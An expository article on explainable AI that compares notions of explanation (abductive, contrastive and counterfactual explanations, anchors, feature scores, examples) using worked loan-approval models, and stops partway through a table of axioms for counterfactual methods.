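# Explanation notions in explainable AI: how they compare, conflict and combine

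## What counts as an explanation of a model's prediction

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, trace the term back half a century to expert systems, an older kind of AI program. Interest returned with machine learning, in which systems learn their behaviour from data. Even the builders of such a system often cannot tell from its parameters why it gave one answer rather than another. Researchers have since produced many methods for explaining these systems, and they use the word "explanation" for very different kinds of output.

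Suppose a bank uses a program that looks at four facts about a loan application: whether the applicant offers no collateral, has defaulted before, has a low income, and already carries high debts. All four are true of one applicant, and the program refuses the loan. The program is the *model*, a function that a learning algorithm has fitted to past cases. It takes an input and returns a class ("refuse" or "grant") or a number (such as a probability of default). The application is the *instance*, the input whose prediction someone wants to explain. Each of the four facts is a *feature*. The features would be pixels in an image or words in a text.

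A *local* explanation concerns this one refusal, while a *global* explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all possible applications. Many ideas have both a local and a global version. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), for instance, covers both sets of features that are enough to determine a single prediction and sets that are enough to determine the prediction for every input.

An explanation is *post hoc* if someone computes it for a finished model. The alternative is to use a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree. Liao and Varshney note that such models can match opaque ones when the data are well structured and the features are meaningful. They add that developers often choose opaque models anyway, for their accuracy or because they take less work. Most post hoc methods approximate the model, so they can miss unusual cases and misdescribe what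 it computes.

### The questions inside "why"

*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) treats an explanation as the answer to a user's question and sorts these questions into nine categories. Liao, Gruen and Miller drew up the list from the methods then available and extended it through interviews with 20 designers of AI products at IBM. Their scheme separates "why" from "why not", "how to be that" and "how to still be this". Someone refused a loan, for example, could ask why the model refused them, why it did not approve them, what is the least they must change to be approved, or what could change without affecting the result. Three of the categories, on training data, performance and the use of outputs, have little to do with the model's reasoning. *Questioning the AI* does not present the list as exhaustive, and the list may well miss things that people want to know, since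 it began from what algorithms could already answer.

Even a simple "why" question can receive different types of answer. In the loan-approval experiment of *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), a participant who asked for the reasons behind a prediction received a chart of feature importance. In a credit demonstration in *ReasonX* (2026), an applicant who asks "why" receives constraints on feature values, which the applicant can compare with a rule for the opposite outcome. Liao and Varshney's guide for designers gives three ways to answer "why": the features that mattered most, a rule that guarantees the prediction, or similar cases with the same outcome.

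It helps to split the applicant's question into five. The answers below assume that the bank's model refuses every applicant who has no collateral and also has either an earlier default or both a low income and high debts.

| Question | Form of the answer | Answer for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| What was enough for the refusal? | A set of features | No collateral and an earlier default, whatever the income and debts |
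| What would have reversed it? | An altered input | The same application with collateral |
| How much did each fact count? | A score for each feature | Missing collateral most, the earlier default next, income and debts least |
| Which past cases resemble it? | Examples | The closest earlier applications and their outcomes |
| What rule does the model follow? | A rule | The full condition for refusal, as stated above |

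Abductive explanations give sets of features that are enough to guarantee the prediction, and anchors give sets that are nearly enough. Counterfactual explanations give the altered input, and SHAP and LIME are the best-known ways to produce scores. All five answers can be correct at once, and none can replace the others. For example, the scores rank income and debts lowest, and a reader can't tell from the scores alone that these two facts together would have the same effect as an earlier default. The full rule contains that information, but for a real model with thousands of features it would be too long to read.

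Other classifications cut across this one. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) sorts explanations by type of output into feature scores, examples, simple substitute models, written justifications and "concepts", meaning higher-level patterns that a method extracts from inside a network. It notes that these types overlap, as when LIME fits a simple substitute model near the instance and then takes feature scores from it.

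### Explanation by example

An example-based explanation consists of one or more data points, usually from the training data, and the reader has to work out what they show. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, sort the examples by their relation to the instance and the model. *Similar cases* are the nearest ones under some measure of distance. *Prototypes* are typical members of a class. *Influential instances* are the training cases whose removal would most change the model. Because a designer can also show the nearest case with a different prediction, some surveys, including Dembinsky and colleagues', count counterfactuals as examples, although a counterfactual may be an invented input that matches no real person. The most common version for loans is to show similar cases. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users'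 Decisions* (2025) showed participants the three training cases closest to the current request, with the AI's prediction for each. *Comparables XAI* (2026) describes how a reader might combine such cases by averaging their outcomes, weighted by similarity. If two refused applications (value 1) have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the new one, and a granted application (value 0) has a similarity of 0.3, the average is (0.9 + 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3) = 0.85, so the reader would expect a refusal.

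Explanations by similar examples depend on how similarity is measured. Distance between raw features picks out the same neighbours whatever the model does, so it describes the data and not the model. Poché and colleagues therefore favour measures that involve the model, such as distance between a network's internal representations of two inputs, or distance with extra weight on the features the model relies on, though they admit it is unclear which is best. The reader may also misunderstand why two cases match. Someone shown two objects that are both red and round may think colour is the point when the model responded to shape. Unless the method checks the predictions, it may also present a "similar" case that received the opposite prediction, which leaves the reader more confused.

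### The model, the world and the audience

People who ask for an explanation of a loan model's prediction may want to know why the model returned "refuse", or why applicants of this kind fail to repay. The bank may want an explanation that persuades the applicant to accept the decision. Much confusion in the field comes from assuming that an explanation that serves one of these purposes also serves another.

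In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish the auditor from the scientist. The auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or legal norms, and may care how it behaves on combinations of features that never occur in reality. The scientist wants to learn about the world through the model, so has to trust it to some degree and can use only those of its properties that correspond to something in the world. Even then, they argue, ordinary predictive models reveal associations, not causes, unless the scientist adds further assumptions. For example, lowering the applicant's debts could lead the bank's model to grant the loan without making the applicant more likely to repay it.

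Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that explaining a model and explaining its data can give different results. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from health-survey data on 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. They then computed importance scores in two ways, one that breaks the correlations between features and one that keeps them. The first gave body mass index no importance, as expected for a feature that is not an input to the model. The second gave it some importance, because it is correlated with features the model does use. This second result is odd as an account of the model but reasonable as an account of the data, and it could help an investigator who suspects that a model reconstructs a forbidden feature from permitted ones.

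Chen and colleagues conclude that an explanation's purpose should decide whether its scores break or keep the correlations between features. On a large set of peer-to-peer loans, they moved each applicant's top-ranked features to the average value and watched the predicted risk of default. The risk fell much faster when the features were ranked by scores that break correlations. That result is nearly guaranteed, since for a linear model these scores rank features by exactly the change this produces, but it confirms that an applicant who wants a different decision from this bank needs an explanation of this bank's model. In a second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The scores that keep correlations recovered more of those 40 genes, so a biologist would rightly prefer them.

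An explanation can persuade people without giving them any information. Liao and Varshney cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues with a food recommendation system, in which explanations that told users nothing useful produced about as much trust as real ones.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *faithfulness*, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from *plausibility*, how convincing the explanation is to people. A separate program trained to imitate human justifications can produce plausible text that isn't guaranteed to be faithful. The same concern applies to language models that explain themselves. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a fluent and persuasive explanation can still miss the computations that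 influenced the output.

A faithful explanation can also look absurd. If the bank's model had learned to refuse applications typed in capital letters, a faithful explanation would have to mention capital letters. A test that scores explanations by their agreement with human expectations would mark it down, and *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) criticizes many existing tests for this. Someone who sees a strange explanation cannot tell from its strangeness whether the model or the explanation method has gone wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

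An explanation can improve users' decisions without describing the model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be unfaithful, that is, false as a description of the model. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for. It could be fine for warning users that a prediction may be wrong, but not for a lender in the United States, who must tell a refused applicant the "principal reasons" for the decision.

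*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The paper attributes this to a gap in the general requirement that an explanation be accurate, because an explanation's form does not determine what it asserts. For the refused applicant, the explanation "no collateral, earlier default" is true if it means that these two facts were enough for the refusal, but false if it means that the refusal depended on each of them, because without the earlier default the low income and high debts would still have led to a refusal. An evaluator therefore has to specify how to read an explanation before testing its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg add that nobody should expect a perfect score, since an explanation simplifies and so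 loses information, and they propose measuring faithfulness by degree.

### Two small models

Checking an explanation against a model's full behavior is easy for very small models but seldom possible for real ones, so the later sections compute each notion on the same two small examples. As in *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) and much other formal work on explanation, a model in these examples is a function from a row of zeros and ones to a single zero or one, and an instance is one such row.

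**Example A** is the bank's rule with variables in place of the names. Here x1 stands for missing collateral, x2 for an earlier default, x3 for low income and x4 for high debts, and the output 1 means "refuse". The model is "x1 and (x2 or (x3 and x4))", and the instance is (1,1,1,1), whose output is 1. The table gives the output for all sixteen inputs.

| Inputs | How many | Output |
|---|---|---|
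| x1 = 0, whatever the other three values | 8 | 0 (grant) |
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, whatever x3 and x4 | 4 | 1 (refuse) |
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, with x3 and x4 both 1 | 1 | 1 (refuse) |
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, with x3 or x4 (or both) 0 | 3 | 0 (grant) |

**Example B** has two features. The model is "not x1, or x2", and the instance is (1,1), again with output 1. The model could be a paperwork check where x1 means the applicant is self-employed and x2 means the applicant has filed accounts. The check fails only for a self-employed applicant who has not filed accounts.

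| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In Example B, self-employment makes no difference to the result once the accounts are on file, but if they are missing, it decides the result. The main notions of explanation disagree on whether x1 belongs in an explanation of the instance (1,1).

Some of those notions need only the tables. Others average over inputs, so they also need a probability for each input. In both examples, each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others, so the average output is 5/16 in example A and 3/4 in example B. This assumption is unrealistic for loan applicants, since low income and high debts tend to go together, but it keeps the arithmetic short and avoids the question of how to handle correlated features.

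## Explanations that say which features are enough

When the refused applicant asks what was enough for the refusal, the answer is a set of features. Let f be the model, v the instance and S a set of features. S is a *weak abductive explanation* if f gives every input that agrees with v on the features in S the same prediction as v. The name comes from abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to something that would account for it.

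A weak abductive explanation can contain unnecessary features. For example, the set of all features always qualifies, because only v agrees with v on every feature. *EXPLAINER* therefore also defines two stricter notions. In the table, z stands for any input, and "z_S = v_S" means that z and v agree on the features in S.

| Notion | Condition on S |
|---|---|
| Weak abductive explanation | For all z: if z_S = v_S, then f(z) = f(v) |
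| Abductive explanation | S is a weak abductive explanation, and no proper subset of S is one |
| Minimum abductive explanation | S is a weak abductive explanation, and no set with fewer features is one |

An abductive explanation thus has no redundant features, and a minimum one has the fewest features possible. For models that return a number, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) replaces the condition f(z) = f(v) with |f(z) − f(v)| ≤ δ, where δ is the largest change in output the user is willing to ignore.

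The same notions go by other names. In logic, a combination of feature values that guarantees an output is an *implicant*. It is a *prime implicant* if removing any value would break that guarantee. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) defines a "sufficient reason" as a prime implicant that the instance satisfies. In example B, the model "not x1, or x2" has two prime implicants, "not x1" and "x2", but only "x2" is a sufficient reason for the instance (1,1), because the instance does not satisfy "not x1". Other papers use "sufficient reason" more broadly, for any weak abductive explanation.

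### Necessary, relevant and irrelevant features

In example A, the model is "x1 and (x2 or (x3 and x4))" and the instance is (1,1,1,1). The notation {1,2} means the set containing x1 and x2. Five of the sixteen sets guarantee the refusal: {1,2}, {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} and {1,2,3,4}. Three of them contain {1,2} plus other features, which leaves {1,2} and {1,3,4} as the abductive explanations. Only {1,2} is a minimum abductive explanation.

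A feature is *necessary* if it is in every abductive explanation and *relevant* if it is in at least one. In example A, all four features are relevant, but only missing collateral (x1) is necessary. A quick test for necessity is to vary one feature while holding the others at their present values. If the prediction can change, no set without that feature is enough. Setting x1 to 0 reverses the refusal, while setting x2, x3 or x4 to 0 alone does not.

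In example B, {2} is the only abductive explanation of the result at (1,1), since x1 makes no difference once x2 is 1. Feature 1 is therefore irrelevant here, even though the model uses it. At (0,1), where the applicant is not self-employed and has filed accounts, either fact alone is enough for the result, so both features are relevant.

A prediction can have a very large number of abductive explanations, so someone has to choose which to show. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, mention two options, which are to show one of the smallest explanations or to count how often each feature occurs across all of them. In example A, x1 occurs in both explanations (2/2) and each other feature occurs in one (1/2).

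Their paper also shows why a model that people can read may still need explaining. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a word letter by letter and accepts or rejects it. One of their automata accepts every five-letter word with a "b" in third position, so the third letter alone is enough to explain why it accepts "bbbbb". A reader who traces its steps would instead credit the first two letters, since these already lead to an accepting state. Decision trees have the same problem. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the path to the prediction tests three features, although two of them guarantee it.

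### Finding an explanation by dropping features

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, compute an abductive explanation by starting with all the features and trying to drop them one at a time. At each attempt, a *solver* checks whether the remaining features still guarantee the prediction. A solver is a program that takes a list of constraints and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. Here the constraints describe the model, fix the remaining features at their present values and require a different prediction. The feature stays if the solver finds such an input and is dropped if the solver proves that none exists.

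Here is the procedure on example A, taking the features in order.

| Feature tried | Features still held | Input with a different prediction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | {2,3,4} | (0,1,1,1) | Keep x1 |
| x2 | {1,3,4} | None | Drop x2 |
| x3 | {1,4} | (1,0,0,1) | Keep x3 |
| x4 | {1,3} | (1,0,1,0) | Keep x4 |

The result is {1,3,4}. In the opposite order, the procedure removes x4 and x3 and the result is {1,2}, so the order decides which abductive explanation the user sees. One pass is enough because if a set of features fails to guarantee the prediction, so does every subset of it, which means a feature that had to stay at one step can't become removable later. The procedure therefore makes one solver call per feature.

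The method needs a mathematical description of the model. Ignatiev and colleagues translate each unit of a neural network into linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for whether the unit is active. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys similar translations for other models, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

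Finding a minimum explanation takes a different search and is generally much harder. The algorithm picks a smallest candidate set, uses the solver to look for a counterexample, and requires all later candidates to include at least one feature on which that counterexample differs from the instance. On example A, the search might start with the empty set, which fails because of (0,0,0,0), so the explanation needs at least one feature. The set {1} fails because of (1,0,0,0), so the explanation needs x2, x3 or x4. The set {2} fails because of (0,1,1,1), so it needs x1. The next candidate could be {1,2}, which succeeds, and no smaller set remains possible. The search uses a duality between abductive and contrastive explanations.

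Ignatiev and colleagues tested both procedures on small neural networks trained on twelve datasets with 9 to 32 features. The deletion procedure finished on all twelve, and its explanations contained 60.5% of the features on average. The search for minimum explanations ran out of time on three datasets. On the other nine, it only reduced the average explanation from about 58% of the features to 53%, which makes the extra computation hard to justify.

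### The objection that the guarantee covers too much

These explanations are often long. Ignatiev and colleagues also explained networks that told two handwritten digits apart, for example 1 from 3, in images of 784 pixels. An average explanation contained 64% of the pixels, or about 500. When the procedure tried to drop pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, it removed the top of the image and kept the bottom. The resulting explanation was logically correct, but they concede that it gives a user no reasonable hint of why the image looked like a 1. Starting with the pixels furthest from the centre produced a different but equally correct explanation.

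Much of the length comes from the definition's requirement to cover "every input". The pixels outside the explanation may take any values, including patterns that no pen would produce, and the prediction must stay the same for all of them. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), a survey of this research, acknowledges the criticism that many of the inputs are unrealistic. *Unifying Formal Explanations* reports a related complaint, that a condition that allows no exceptions can make explanations too large to be informative.

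Whether this is a defect depends on the user. An auditor may want impossible inputs included, but an applicant would usually prefer a shorter answer that holds for real people. The two ways to get a shorter answer are to consider fewer inputs and to tolerate some exceptions.

### Considering fewer inputs

Suppose every applicant with a low income also has high debts. Then x4 = 1 whenever x3 = 1, so in example A the set {1,3} is enough for the refusal. The abductive explanations become {1,2} and {1,3}, and x4 is no longer relevant. The definition stays the same, except that z now ranges only over the possible inputs.

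Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, develop this idea and prove that it never makes explanations longer. For every explanation computed without the constraint, there is one computed with it that uses the same features or only some of them. Their method treats the model's output on impossible inputs as undefined, so these inputs can't be counterexamples to an explanation. Giving them the output 0 instead would allow them to be counterexamples. In example A, the input (1,1,1,0) would become a counterexample to {1,2}, and the explanation would grow to {1,2,4}.

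Constraints can also make some explanations redundant. If everyone with a low income had defaulted before, {1,3} would again be enough for the refusal, but {1,2} would already cover every applicant that {1,3} covered. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring constraints can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations. It discards them by comparing coverage, the set of instances each one explains.

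Some constraints are known in advance, such as the prerequisites for a university course, but according to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), most are not, and researchers have to infer them from data. In the experiments it reports, inferred constraints led to smaller abductive explanations. The guarantee then depends on the inferred constraints being correct, and a rare but possible applicant may violate one that held throughout the data.

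A more drastic restriction is to check the explanation only against a sample of inputs, such as the bank's past applications. This requires only the model's predictions on the sample, not a solver or a description of the model. But explanations from a small sample can contradict each other. For example, a sample might contain only two applicants, (1,1,1,1), whom the model refused, and (0,1,0,1), whose loan it granted. Within this sample, a low income is enough for refusal and collateral is enough for approval. A new applicant with both a low income and collateral matches both explanations. More generally, *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) proves that some desirable properties of such methods are incompatible, so a designer has to give up at least one.

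### Accepting some exceptions

The other way to shorten an explanation is to require only that the prediction stay the same with high probability. For a threshold δ between 0 and 1, a set S is a *δ-sufficient reason* if

Pr[ f(z) = f(v) | z_S = v_S ] ≥ δ,

where z is a random input. With δ = 1, and every input having some positive probability, this is the weak abductive explanation again. When features are binary and all inputs equally likely, the probability is simply the share of completions that keep the prediction, a completion being any way of filling in the features outside S.

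In example A, holding x1 at 1 leaves eight completions. The model refuses the four with x2 = 1 and one more, (1,0,1,1), so {1} has probability 5/8. Holding x1 and x3 at 1 leaves four completions, and the model refuses all but (1,0,1,0), so {1,3} has probability 3/4. At δ = 0.6, missing collateral (x1 = 1) would explain the refusal on its own. At δ = 0.75, {1,3} qualifies and neither feature can be dropped, but {1,2} would be a better choice because it is just as short and guarantees the refusal. Giving up the guarantee to get a shorter explanation can be more worthwhile in other models. In the decision tree of Izza and colleagues, the guarantee needs two features, but one of them alone preserves the prediction in 15 of 16 completions.

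The probabilities depend on the assumed distribution. If low income nearly always came with high debts, the probability for {1,3} would be close to 1 instead of 3/4. Also, when a prediction is common, the empty set can be a δ-sufficient reason even though it explains nothing. In example B, three quarters of all inputs have the output 1, so the empty set is a δ-sufficient reason for any δ up to 3/4.

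Second, holding more features can make the prediction *less* likely. In example B the probability is 3/4 with no features held but 1/2 with x1 held, because self-employed applicants fail the check more often. As a result, the deletion procedure can return a larger set than necessary. At δ = 3/4, if the procedure tries to drop x2 first, it fails because {1} has probability 1/2. It then drops x1 and returns {2}, although the empty set is enough.

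Further passes would fix that case but not all cases. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) show this in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* with a three-feature tree that outputs 0 when exactly one feature is 0, and 1 otherwise. At the instance (1,1,1), the empty set has probability 5/8, but dropping any one feature from the full set lowers the probability from 1 to 1/2. At δ = 5/8, the procedure would therefore stop immediately and keep all three features, even though the empty set meets the threshold.

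### Anchors

Anchors are a widely used type of explanation related to δ-sufficient reasons, and finding them requires only the ability to query the model. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an anchor as a rule that is true of the instance and has high *precision*, which is the probability that a random input satisfying the rule receives the same prediction. It sets the precision threshold at 0.95. For a model that predicted the outcome of online loans, one anchor for the prediction "bad loan" was a credit score of 649 or less.

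When several rules pass the threshold, the method selects the one with the highest *coverage*, the probability that a random input satisfies the rule. The values below use the distribution assumed for example A.

| Features in the rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5/16 | 1 |
| {1} | 5/8 | 1/2 |
| {1,3} | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 1/4 |
| {1,3,4} | 1 | 1/8 |

Both abductive explanations pass, and {1,2} wins because it applies to twice as many applicants.

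Nobody can compute precision exactly for a real model, so the method estimates it from samples. With tabular data, it holds the features in the rule fixed and takes the others from rows of a dataset. With text, it replaces the words outside the rule with similar ones. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. On example A, it would first add x1, which raises precision the most, and then x2. It keeps several candidates at once, ten in the paper's experiments, to avoid getting stuck after a bad choice. It accepts a rule only when the samples show with high confidence that its precision is above the threshold. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that the result is not guaranteed to be close to the best rule. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), the default software for text minimizes the length of the rule instead of maximizing coverage, because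 coverage can take a lot of computation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on held-out data from three tabular datasets, with three types of model for each. Average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%, close to or above the target. Average coverage was much lower, from 1.1% to 28.6%, so a single anchor gives little information about the model as a whole. Anchors also become long near a decision boundary. One model placed a person in the higher income group with a probability of only 0.57, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions.

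An anchor is usually not an abductive explanation, though it can look like a guarantee to someone who doesn't know how the method found it. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) used a solver to check anchors for boosted-tree models against the entire input space. On four of five datasets, 80.5% to 99.7% of the anchors were "optimistic", meaning that some input satisfied the rule but received a different prediction. On the fifth, a set of loans, only 3.0% were. These figures do not refute the method, because anchors are only meant to have 95% precision, and some of the counterexamples may be inputs that never occur.

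Izza and colleagues compared the precision of Anchors with that of their own method for decision trees and judged Anchors much worse. However, their definition of precision treats all combinations of feature values as equally likely, whereas Anchors draws on rows of real data. A rule can hold for 95% of the bank's actual applicants but for a much smaller share of all possible applicants.

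## Explanations that say what would change the prediction

When the refused applicant asks what would have reversed the decision, the answer can be a set of features to change or a complete altered application. As before, f is the model and v is the instance. A set of features S is a *weak contrastive explanation* if changing only features in S can change the prediction for v. It is a *contrastive explanation* if, in addition, no proper subset of S is a weak contrastive explanation. A *counterfactual explanation* is an altered input z with f(z) ≠ f(v), usually one close to v.

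In example A, the model is "x1 and (x2 or (x3 and x4))" and the instance is (1,1,1,1). Changing x1 reverses the refusal, and no other single change does. Changing x2 together with x3 or x4 also reverses it, but changing only x3 and x4 does not, because the earlier default (x2) remains. The contrastive explanations are therefore {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}. The applicant would have received the loan with collateral, or with no earlier default and either a higher income or lower debts.

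*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In its opening example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 does not get a loan but would have got it with £45,000. A contrastive explanation would name only the income, while the counterfactual also gives the new value. This difference disappears when features are 0 or 1, since each has only one other value.

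### The nearest and the furthest input

If the distance between two inputs is the number of features on which they differ (the Hamming distance), the nearest counterfactuals change exactly the features in a smallest contrastive explanation. In example A, the only nearest counterfactual is (0,1,1,1), which corresponds to the contrastive explanation {1}. The sets {2,3} and {2,4} are also contrastive explanations, because neither contains a smaller set of features that can change the prediction, but they require two changes and so do not give nearest counterfactuals. With other distances, the nearest counterfactual may change more features than any contrastive explanation requires.

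Arenas and colleagues use the Hamming distance to define two queries. An input solves *minimum change required* if it receives a different prediction and every closer input keeps the original one. An input solves *maximum change allowed* if it keeps the original prediction and every more distant input receives a different one. In example A, (0,1,1,1), at distance 1, solves the first query, and (1,1,0,0), at distance 2, solves the second. The second input describes an applicant with a higher income and lower debts whom the model would still refuse, while anyone who differs from the original applicant in three or four ways gets the loan. Not every pair of changes preserves the refusal, since (1,0,0,1) is also at distance 2 and reverses it.

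### Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other

A *hitting set* of a collection of sets contains at least one element of each set in the collection, and it is minimal if no proper subset is also a hitting set. The contrastive explanations of example A are {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}. A set that hits all three must contain 1 and either 2 or both 3 and 4, so the minimal hitting sets are {1,2} and {1,3,4}, which are the abductive explanations. Conversely, a set hits both abductive explanations if it contains 1, or if it contains 2 and either 3 or 4. The minimal hitting sets are then the contrastive explanations {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}.

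This holds for every classifier. A set of features S guarantees the prediction exactly when no change to the other features can reverse it. This means that the features outside S contain no contrastive explanation, so S includes a feature from every contrastive explanation. The sets that guarantee the prediction are therefore the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets. Conversely, changing the features in S can reverse the prediction exactly when the features outside S do not guarantee it. Those outside features then contain no abductive explanation, so S includes a feature from every abductive explanation.

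*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) derived the theorem from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. It follows that a feature forms a contrastive explanation by itself exactly when it is necessary, as x1 is in example A. It also follows that a feature is relevant exactly when at least one contrastive explanation contains it.

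The duality makes it possible to list all explanations and know that the list is complete. Suppose a solver has found the contrastive explanations {1} and {2,3} in example A. Their minimal hitting sets are {1,2} and {1,3}. {1,2} guarantees the refusal, so it is an abductive explanation. {1,3} does not, because (1,0,1,0) matches the instance on {1,3} but is not refused. It differs from the instance on {2,4}, which is the missing contrastive explanation. Adding {2,4} changes the minimal hitting sets to {1,2} and {1,3,4}. Both guarantee the refusal, which proves that no explanation of either kind is missing.

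Ignatiev and colleagues listed all explanations in this way for boosted-tree models on six datasets. Depending on the dataset, the average prediction had 1.8 to 59.2 abductive explanations and 2.0 to 66.8 contrastive ones. Finding them took 16 to 748 solver calls on average. The contrastive explanations tended to be shorter, averaging 1.4 to 3.6 features, which helps a reader who will see only one.

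*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that listing all the contrastive explanations for a single decision tree's prediction takes polynomial time. Each path to a different prediction conflicts with the instance on some set of features, and the contrastive explanations are the sets that contain no other such set. The abductive explanations can then be computed as hitting sets of the contrastive ones, though there may be far too many abductive explanations to list.

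The theorem does not cover questions about one particular alternative. Suppose a bank's model can refuse an application, grant it or refer it to an employee. A refused applicant may ask only what would have led to "grant". Keeping at least one feature from each answer unchanged rules out "grant", but does not necessarily guarantee a refusal, because the model might still refer the application.

### How the distance changes the answer

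Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual for a model with a numerical output by solving

min over z, max over λ: λ(f(z) − y)² + d(v, z),

where y is the desired output and d is a distance. The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second penalizes moving away from the instance. In practice, they increase λ until the output is close enough to y. They repeat the search from several random starting points, because it can get stuck at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

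The result depends on d. Suppose a bank grants a loan when twice the applicant's income minus the debts is at least 50, with both in thousands of pounds. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 20 scores 40, so the bank refuses the loan. The nearest application that succeeds could be any of these:

| Distance | Income | Debts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed features | 35 or more | 20 |
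| (equally near) | 30 | 10 or less |
| Sum of the changes | 35 | 20 |
| Straight-line distance | 34 | 18 |
| Sum of the changes, with income changes divided by 4 and debt changes by 10 | 30 | 10 |

The straight-line answer changes both features even though changing either would be enough, so {income, debts} is not a contrastive explanation. The last row divides each change by how much that feature typically varies among applicants. Recording debts in units of £10,000 would also switch the second answer from income to debts, without any change in the applicant or the bank.

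Wachter and colleagues found similar effects in a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For each student, they looked for the smallest change that would give an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Measuring change by squared straight-line distance gave an impossible grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. Scaling that distance for the spread of each feature gave 2.9 and 34.1. They recommend adding up the changes after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation, which kept the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

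They recommend this distance partly because it tends to change few features, which makes the result easier to understand. Minimizing the number of changed features would be more direct, but *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that this number is not differentiable and is therefore hard to minimize efficiently. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) describes a common compromise: count the categorical features that change, scale the changes in numerical features, and add the two. Which counterfactual is closest depends on the distance chosen, so calling one "the closest" means little without naming the distance.

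### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a model misclassify it. Like a counterfactual, it is an input close to v with a different prediction. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) treats the two definitions as formally equivalent and asks why counterfactuals seem to explain something when adversarial examples do not.

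Counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples partly in how they measure distance from the original input. According to *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), counterfactuals should change a few important features to be understandable, whereas adversarial examples often spread tiny changes across the input. However, *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent. Wachter and colleagues say that adversarially altered images seem to lie just outside the space of real images, so a counterfactual should be a possible input as well as a close one.

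An adversarial example can still be an accurate and useful explanation of the model. Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) trained a model to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For one real image of a 6, changing a single pixel reversed the prediction, and many of the pixels that had this effect were at the edge. The generated images often had a few grey pixels there, and the model had learned to rely on them. Such an explanation would be useless to an applicant, but a developer would learn from it that the model depends on a flaw in the data.

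### Nine axioms and five types of counterfactual

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) ask what a method for producing counterfactuals can guarantee. They treat an explanation as a set of feature values and define nine axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every prediction has at least one explanation |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
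| Equivalence | Instances with the same prediction have the same explanations |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values that the instance has |
| Coreness | An explanation contains only values shared by all inputs with this prediction |
| Sceptical validity | Every input that differs from the instance on exactly the explanation's features has another prediction |
| Novelty | An explanation contains only values that the instance lacks |
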